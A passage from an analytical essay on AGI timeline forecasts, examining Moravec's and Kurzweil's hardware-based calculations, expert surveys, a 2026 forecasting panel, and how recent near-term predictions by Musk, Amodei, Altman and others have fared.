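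Moravec also had an explanation for AI's slow progress. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Falling prices had saved them money without giving them faster machines, so AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. In 1997, personal computers passed 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take another twenty doublings, which gives 2017 at one doubling a year, the rate he saw in the 1990s, or 2037 at one every two years, the rate he reported for the 1950s to the 1970s.

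Moravec's 1997 essay refers only loosely to the middle of the century. He expected much faster progress over the next fifty years, to 2047, than over the previous fifty, but this forecast doesn't set a date for human-level machines. He added that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of reaching that level in a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

### Kurzweil's calculation

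Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives two dates that people often confuse. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which he took to show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, and he expected the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument for 2045 in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015).

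Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. He expects the world to spend a billion times that much, $1 trillion, on computing each year, so each year's new machines will add about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ and rounds humanity up to ten billion brains, which also comes to 10²⁶. Each year's new machines would therefore match the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the singularity because he thinks it doesn't yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Spending $1 trillion would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he sets the date of the singularity at 2045.

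| Step | Kurzweil's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s | Price data up to 2005, then a projection |
| Yearly spending on computing | Over $100 billion in 2005, $1 trillion by 2030 | An estimate for 2005, then a projection |
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | An assumption, scaled up from small parts of the brain |
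| All human brains | 10²⁶ calculations per second | The brain assumption times ten billion people |
| Threshold for the singularity | A billion times all human brains | A choice |

The price data are the strongest part of Kurzweil's argument. In his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. His spending figure is less reliable. The main text puts world spending on computation at over $100 billion a year, while his appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the resources already available at about $1 trillion.

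For the brain, he used Moravec's estimate based on the retina, a similar one based on the hearing system, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The results were between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and he took their closeness as evidence that they were right. But all three assume that a small region is representative of the whole brain. He then chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Simulating the behaviour of every neuron would need about 10¹⁹, though he thought this was necessary only for copying a particular person's mind.

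To project prices forward, Kurzweil assumes that growth will keep speeding up. The appendix gives his reasoning. Let V be computing power per dollar and W be knowledge of how to build computers. If power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power, then

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources people put into computing, N, also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, and the solution becomes

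W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t))

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The result depends on each unit of computing effort adding at least as much knowledge as the last. If improvements become harder to find, growth will be slower.

Kurzweil's curve passes smoothly through 2045, so the date of his singularity depends on where he puts the threshold. He considered formulas that do reach infinity at a definite date, such as dW/dt = W², but rejected them because matter and energy seem to be finite. AI Impacts asks why the disruption should come at a billion times human capacity rather than at human capacity, which the curve reaches in the early 2030s.

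AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares all existing brains with one year's production of computers instead of all existing computers. That probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The bigger gap in his argument is software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware wasn't enough, and expected the software of intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. But he never established how much understanding of the brain was needed, so we can't use the doubling to predict when we would have enough.

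Kurzweil correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but there was no human-level software to run on it. Better software can also bring a date forward. Wood repeats a calculation by Geordie Rose, a maker of quantum computers, that factoring a 75-digit number would take ten years on a 2007 supercomputer with a 1977 algorithm, but three years on a 1977 Apple II with a 2007 algorithm. A forecast based on hardware alone could therefore be too late as easily as too early.

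### Changing the assumptions

If Kurzweil's figure for the brain were too low by a factor of 1,000, a machine would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second to match a person. Kurzweil says this would delay the singularity by about eight years, to 2053. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so the delay would be ten years, to 2055, if computing power per dollar doubled every year, and twenty years, to 2065, if it doubled every two years. Because growth is exponential, even a thousandfold error moves the date by only a decade or two, and the exact threshold matters less than the growth rate, as with METR's time horizons.

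The growth rate is the weakest part of the case for 2045. For $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2032 and 10²⁶ in 2045, computing power per dollar has to double thirty times in thirteen years, or about every five months. The fastest rate in Kurzweil's data was one doubling a year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2062, and at one doubling every two years, in 2092. Kurzweil suggests that specialised chips could raise the early 2030s figure to 10²⁰, in which case yearly doubling would reach 10²⁶ in 2052.

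The book's own formula doesn't give 2045 either. In the appendix, Kurzweil fits this curve to twentieth-century prices, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The projection reaches 10¹⁶, the equivalent of one brain, in about 2023 and 10²⁶ in about 2049. The second date is four years later than 2045, which is a small discrepancy for such a long projection, but it means that there is little support for the exact year.

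### How Kurzweil's predictions turned out

Kurzweil's reputation gives the 2045 date much of its weight, and outsiders have checked some of his earlier forecasts. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade the statements in random order. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date.

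Volunteers made 531 assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. They rated 27% "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and couldn't classify 11%. That makes 42% at least weakly true. A second group of volunteers was harsher and marked 57% false or weakly false, but it worked without random ordering or blinding. Kurzweil's own reviews found 102 of 108 predictions (94%) correct in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

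Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's score of 42% was impressive, because many of his predictions were specific and specific predictions are easy to get wrong. How impressive it is depends on what a well-informed person would have scored in 1999, and nobody collected a comparison. The researchers were less impressed by his assessment of his own predictions, which suggested to them that he doesn't learn much from his misses. They advised trusting his model of computing trends more than his judgement.

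They did not extend that trust to his broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", which treats the evolution of life and the progress of technology as one accelerating process. A few different meteor impacts, or an industrial revolution in ancient Greece, would have completely changed the timing of that process, and they could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law. The graded predictions mostly concern how computers would spread through daily life over ten years. They are some evidence about Kurzweil's judgment of computing, but he made the 2045 prediction forty years ahead, about something that has never happened before.

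### What Justin Rattner said in 2008

Intel turned forty in July 2008, and its chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, marked the anniversary by talking about the next forty years, to 2048. In an interview with him published by Computerworld New Zealand, the reporter mentioned 2050 as a time when daily life would be very different. Rattner himself claimed that technology would bring human and machine intelligence "together".

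On August 21 he gave a keynote at Intel's developer forum in San Francisco. He said he would look forty years ahead, to a future in which "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence". He played a video of Kurzweil, then said the singularity "might be only a few decades away". Later he said Intel was making steady progress towards it. He endorsed the general direction but gave no year, and 2050 does not appear in Intel's transcript.

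The 2050 date appeared in the publicity. Intel (2008) headed its press release "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050", but the release quoted Rattner making a much weaker claim, that "there is speculation" that machines could overtake human reasoning "in the not so distant future". That quote isn't in the keynote transcript, but it reappears in two news reports, whose writers probably took it from the release. *The dawn of intelligent machines*, a BBC report by Shiels, opened with Intel predicting that machines could surpass human intelligence by 2050. When the BBC spoke to Rattner, he said only that the two kinds of intelligence would "come much closer together" within forty years. Smalley (2008) left out even the "could" in its headline, *Rattner: Machines more intelligent than us by 2050*.

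Other outlets changed the claim in other ways. iTnews' *Intel predicts AI within forty years* quoted Rattner as saying that "machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence", which turned other people's opinion into a company plan. ITPro's *IDF 2008* (2008) quoted the "many people think" line correctly, but its introduction attributed to Intel the claim that machines would soon know more than people.

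A year later, Rattner sounded even more cautious. ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009) quotes him as saying it was "not inconceivable" that machines would one day match humans, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs".

Rattner's evidence in the keynote was mostly demonstrations, including lasers on chips, wireless power and a robot that picked up plastic mugs. One of his guests, the Intel researcher Jason Campbell, was working on materials that change shape. Campbell said that in four years his estimate of how long this would take had dropped from fifty years to "a couple more years". Rattner attributed the drop to exponential progress, but eighteen years later no phone that can change into a bracelet is on sale.

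### The surveys

Surveys of AI researchers also produced mid-century dates. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the definition in later HLMI surveys, which covered every task.

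*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the later surveys. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average passed 50%, so these dates aren't the middle respondent's answers. In the 2023 survey, the average passed 10% in 2027.

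The thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023 followed the launch of ChatGPT and other rapid progress. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

The format of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey did. The researchers gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, as in "by what year is there a 50% chance?". They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. The published date, 2047, combines both groups' answers.

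The survey gave 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for full automation of labour. The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities can't explain the gap, because the researchers used both formats for both questions. They say they don't know what explains it, but they point to two differences. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has pictured machine intelligence in general.

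In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations was more than sixty years after the date for tasks, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues used a third method, asking researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come while they had worked in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, or 2042. Two of the three methods therefore give dates in the 2040s, but if people can put nearly the same event in 2047 or 2116, neither date can be a precise measure of what they believe.

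### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent survey uses a more careful definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and then estimated when this would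 happen if it did. A footnote to the report defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test of quality.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

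The experts give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and half of the remaining 80% is 40%. By the same arithmetic, they give about a 20% chance by 2039 and don't reach even odds until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions. The dates are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

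The panel also forecast how long the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

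The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. That is close to the average for METR's whole series but far slower than the rate since 2023, so they seem to have expected a return to the older pace. The experts' median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours, also at 80% success, was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's benchmark covers mainly software, so a panellist could have underestimated progress on it and still be right about AGI in 2050. But anyone who reached 2050 partly by assuming the slower pace has a reason to choose an earlier date.

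### Does agreement on 2050 count as confirmation?

Kurzweil's 2045, the 2023 survey's 2047 and the panel's 2050 are dates for different things, though they look as if they support one another. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, while the survey's date for HLMI was 2047, so their dates for human-level machines may be as much as eighteen years apart. The survey respondents also didn't expect a singularity to follow at once. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years, which from 2047 means 2077. The panel left out physical work.

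Some of the agreement also comes from a common source. Kurzweil used Moravec's retina estimate, and Rattner showed his audience a video of Kurzweil and cited Kurzweil's book. The Foresight Institute's *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence gathers support* then passed on a report that Rattner had backed Kurzweil's idea. A reader who encountered all three men might think that three experts had independently reached the same conclusion, when most of the argument was Kurzweil's. Forecasters may also share motives, if there is any truth to the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just before they expect to die.

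People also favor round numbers. Rattner's forty years came from a company anniversary, and the headline on Intel's press release gave the date as 2050 instead of 2048. The survey that asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead gave respondents round numbers to start from. Averaging can also make forecasters seem to agree when they don't. If some researchers say 2030 and others say 2100, the combined forecast may land near the middle of the century even though hardly anyone expects AGI then. Individual answers in the 2022 and 2023 surveys did vary widely.

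The surveys still deserve more weight than the headlines. Thousands of researchers answered them, and their answers changed by thirteen years when AI improved quickly. People who were only repeating a familiar date wouldn't have changed their answers. But this also means the surveys have only recently come to agree with Kurzweil. In 2022 the survey date was 2060, fifteen years after his.

A prediction of 2050 now sounds cautious. When Moravec wrote in 1997, many of his colleagues thought human-level machines were centuries away, and in 2008 the BBC warned that the idea of 2050 might scare some readers. Now Lifland and colleagues expect automated AI researchers in 2027, and Sarma and colleagues find central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Somebody who says 2050 today is predicting that machines that can already do 27-hour software tasks will need almost another quarter of a century to manage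 the rest of human work. That could be right, since much of the rest is harder to score and to train for, but predictions of a long delay also need evidence.

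## What became of the AGI dates announced since 2023?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, prominent people have announced AGI dates much closer than 2045 or 2050. Some of those dates have passed, so these forecasts can already be scored, while forecasts for 2045 or 2050 can't. The table lists nine of the closer forecasts, chosen because they are well known or easy to check, so the share that failed is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail in general.

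| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Outcome by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Shapiro: AGI | 2023 | September 2024 | Missed |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Aidan McLaughlin: 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed, though Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
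| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, then probably reached at Anthropic but not across the industry |
| Julian Schrittwieser: AI works autonomously for a full day | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met, at a 50% success rate |
| OpenAI: AI can make very small discoveries | 2025 | 2026 | Met |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open, but Musk now gives a later date |
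| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman: AGI within the presidential term | 2025 | January 2029 | Open |

### Musk's "next year"

In April 2024, Elon Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). He based this mainly on hardware, saying that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, while software breakthroughs kept coming (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

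At those rates, the world would have had roughly 50 to 3,000 times as much AI hardware by the end of 2025. Musk didn't say how much hardware it would take to make a machine smarter than a person, so he couldn't derive a date from the trend.

Musk also gave a later deadline in the same interview. *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year*, a Reuters story in the Otago Daily Times, quotes him as defining AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expecting it "probably next year, within two years", or by April 2026. Both deadlines passed without such a machine. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, rated the 2025 forecast "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A model can beat nearly everyone at one kind of work and fail at another that most adults can do, and Musk never said which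 tasks would count.

In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Less than four weeks remain before that deadline, and he has already replaced the forecast. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September, according to Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, he said AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists an earlier claim, from 2020, that AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years.

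Marcus describes the August statement as the 2024 prediction with the date quietly pushed back. That is mostly fair, although Musk also changed the content by leaving out any task that involves "shaping atoms". In April 2024, Musk's date was almost 21 months away. In August 2026, nearly 29 months later, it was still 16 months away, so it had moved back by two years.

Elon Musk has pushed back his larger prediction, that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined, by about two years. In 2024 he expected this to happen in five years. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it was still about five years away, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026).

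None of this shows that 2027 is wrong. The evidence for short timelines is far better than it was in 2024, and Musk's date is now close to those of forecasters who publish their reasoning. But if AGI arrives in 2027, his forecast will deserve little credit, because anyone who predicts AGI "next year" every year will eventually be right if it ever arrives.

### Commentators with large audiences

David Shapiro, who makes YouTube videos about AI, predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive within eighteen months, by September 2024. AGI was still far off by then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, reports that Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes.

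By 2025 Shapiro had missed a date for AGI and was predicting something harder, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. "The curve is steepening," he wrote. "ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed." He was right about the curve, since the doubling time of METR's time horizons has fallen from about seven months to about four. But a steeper curve can't confirm a future date unless somebody also knows where on the curve superintelligence lies.

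Another popular account, @kimmonismus, predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor marked that false. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose predicted that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His prediction is easier to check because people can establish whether a company has made such a claim even if they disagree about whether it is true.

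### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most disputed forecast of the period on March 10, 2025. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

He argued that models had improved steadily since 2019 as developers gave them more data and computing power, and that predictions that sounded crazy then, such as models earning billions of dollars and helping people code, had come true. He also said that coding was among the areas where AI was progressing fastest. These are reasonable grounds for expecting rapid growth in AI-written code, but he offered no figures to support either the 90% or the six months.

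Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of "all the code produced", and on that reading he missed badly. About six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI had generated 20% to 25% of the code that companies actually put to use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but later figures are also far below 90%. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* draws on estimates from developers at more than 500 organisations of how much of their merged code (code accepted into a team's shared codebase) AI had written in the first quarter of 2026. These estimates are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for the true share to be 90%.

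The most charitable reading is that he meant only Anthropic's code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt used that reading and still thought the forecast had probably failed. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged lines. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, would bring the company's share closer to 90%, but few people would count code that way.

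Amodei has given different accounts of whether his prediction about AI-written code came true. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly thought he was predicting that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

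Amodei has a point about the engineers. In the original talk he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that their productivity would rise for as long as they had such work to do. But Greenblatt had counted lines of code, not jobs, so the misunderstanding doesn't excuse the missed deadline. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and a forecast like that should fail about one time in three. He was more bothered that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the miss.

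Anthropic later reached the share Amodei had forecast, or came close. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the figure at "90%-plus" in a 2026 podcast that TechSpot reported. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. A listener who heard Amodei's forecast and instead expected the share to stay small for several years would have been much further off than he was.

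The milestone also mattered less than it sounded. Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write low-value code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

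Amodei later made a more demanding forecast, saying in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The twelve months end in January 2027. According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and humans still largely chose what to build.

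### A Millennium problem, eleven months late

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2024, mathematicians had solved one. That year Aidan McLaughlin, who writes about AI on X, put a 60% probability on one of the others being solved in 2025 by a model in OpenAI's o-series, a line of models that reason at length before they answer. No o-series model solved any of them in 2025.

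On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found it with Claude, guiding the approach until near the end, when the model was further along than he was. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

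McLaughlin's forecast still failed. The proof came almost eleven months after his deadline, from a different company's model. Someone who had given the event he predicted a 5% chance made the better forecast, because the question was about 2025. But many people would have chosen 5% because they thought AI was decades away from such a proof, and they were more wrong about the technology than McLaughlin was. A tally of hits and misses doesn't show this difference, because it counts a forecast that was eleven months early the same as one that was fifty years early.

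In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date, because it would take a new insight. They were right that nobody could name the month. McLaughlin gave no derivation for his number, and he wasn't predicting this proof in particular, since solving any of the six open problems would have counted.

Their distinction between insight and steady work looks weaker now, though. Companies spent years making models larger and training them for longer, which is steady work that people can plan and budget for, and it produced a system that could help find an idea mathematicians had sought since 1859. A forecaster may therefore be able to extrapolate towards some insights without knowing what they are. It is unclear how far this extends beyond mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Models did much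 worse at inventing a training method in Epoch AI's October test.

The programmer Victor Taelin also tied his date to proofs. In 2024 he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software such as Lean) as well as he could. His company missed the deadline. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis surely meets his definition. That definition made his forecast easy to check, but few people would say that proving theorems is enough for AGI.

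### Forecasts that came true

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". He was extrapolating from measurements such as METR's. In March 2025 the longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete, was about an hour. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would not have reached eight hours until December 2026, so his date depended on the faster recent growth continuing, which it did. By METR's measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks by the spring of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview was put at 16 hours or more in May.

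Those figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, Mythos Preview managed tasks of only about three hours, so Schrittwieser's forecast missed by that standard. He didn't specify a rate, but it is fair to count the forecast as met by METR's usual 50% standard.

OpenAI's 2025 forecast was too modest, even though companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to promise too much. The company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. But a significant discovery, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came more than a year before 2028.

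Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came closer to being right. He thought AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year, a forecast Taylor lists under 2026. Whether he was right depends on how much credit to give Claude for work that a human mathematician began.

### Taylor's yearly review

Taylor graded eleven predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, and found that eight were wrong because they overestimated progress. One of these said that a model would score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Taylor also marked one of her own predictions false because she had doubted that models would solve a certain word puzzle and they did. A forecast about the algorithms that developers use in training was partly correct, and only a cautious forecast by Marcus was fully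 correct.

Taylor points out that a selection effect could produce this pattern even if forecasters in general were unbiased. People who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon. Suppose a hundred researchers guess what AI will do next year, and their guesses scatter evenly around the truth. If only the ten most excited post their guesses, nearly all the public predictions will be too optimistic. Taylor also calls hers a convenience sample, and eleven predictions are too few to support a precise error rate.

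Keenable's list has a similar but more serious problem. It contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people, going back to 1950, and only two were too pessimistic. Because it includes only misses, nobody can use it to work out how often forecasters are right. It also requires a deadline that has passed, which makes overly optimistic predictions more likely to appear. A prediction of AGI by 2025 fails when that year ends without AGI, but a prediction of no AGI before 2060 can join the list only if AGI arrives earlier, however poor the reasoning behind it.

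The errors of 2025 therefore don't justify adding a standard delay to every current forecast. Forecasters who overestimated progress one year can underestimate it the next, especially when the pace changes. Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both seem to have underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

### Deadlines still to come

The nearest major deadline is Anthropic's. In a submission to the White House on March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that "powerful AI" systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It said these systems would match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use any digital interface that a person can use, work on their own for hours, days or even weeks, and control physical equipment through digital connections.

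In its public announcement, Anthropic turned the possibility into an expectation and dropped most of 2027 from the range, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Intel's publicists did much the same to Justin Rattner's remarks in 2008. Four days after Anthropic's submission, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% or 80% confidence, that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates were two, three or "maybe four years" away. His range, March 2027 to March 2029, began roughly where his company's ended.

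Greenblatt examined the forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) and called Anthropic the only AI company he knew of with an official AGI timeline. He noted that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean only about 25%. The difference affects how the forecast should be scored, because a company that meant 25% will have made no particular error if nothing qualifies by the spring of 2027.

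He expected the forecast to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. Redwood Research anticipated that by early that year AI might be making research engineering inside the leading companies about twice as fast. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, which is at least as large a speedup, so events have also moved faster than this sceptic expected.

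With only a few months left, Anthropic's forecast will probably fail on a strict reading of its definition. There is a strong case that Claude meets the definition in mathematics, and public models can do software tasks that take a person more than a day. But meeting it across "most disciplines" requires much more than this. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. In June, Anthropic itself reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. The forecast has a better chance on a looser reading. One reader of Taylor's review has already argued that the definition covers only what a Nobel laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas prizewinning discoveries take years.

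Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends on January 20, 2029. He didn't define AGI when he said this. In September 2024, he had said it was "possible" that superintelligence would arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). That remark is nearly impossible to score. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is the middle of 2038, and since he said only that it was possible, he wouldn't be wrong if superintelligence never came.

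Vague terms can also let a forecaster declare success too early. In 2026, after Altman and Musk both made remarks about the singularity, Marcus published *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He checked several common definitions, including runaway technological growth and the merging of people with machines, and found that none had come true and that neither man had said which definition he meant.

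Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a forecast that should be easier to judge because he specified an event, a date and a probability. In May, he put the odds at more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor before 2029, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). People will still have to agree on how much human help "fully" allows, preferably before 2028.

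## Do forecasters choose dates that suit them?

Critics often suspect that forecasters choose AGI dates that suit them. An ageing forecaster may hope that AGI will arrive in time to save his life. Researchers may prefer a date close enough to make their work sound important but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong before they retire. If forecasters do this, their dates should cluster in predictable places, and several people have checked whether they do.

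### The Maes–Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by downloading their minds into computers. They believed that the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do this, so they only had to stay alive until somebody built one. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to a later book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted downloading, plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and found that the two matched for all of them.

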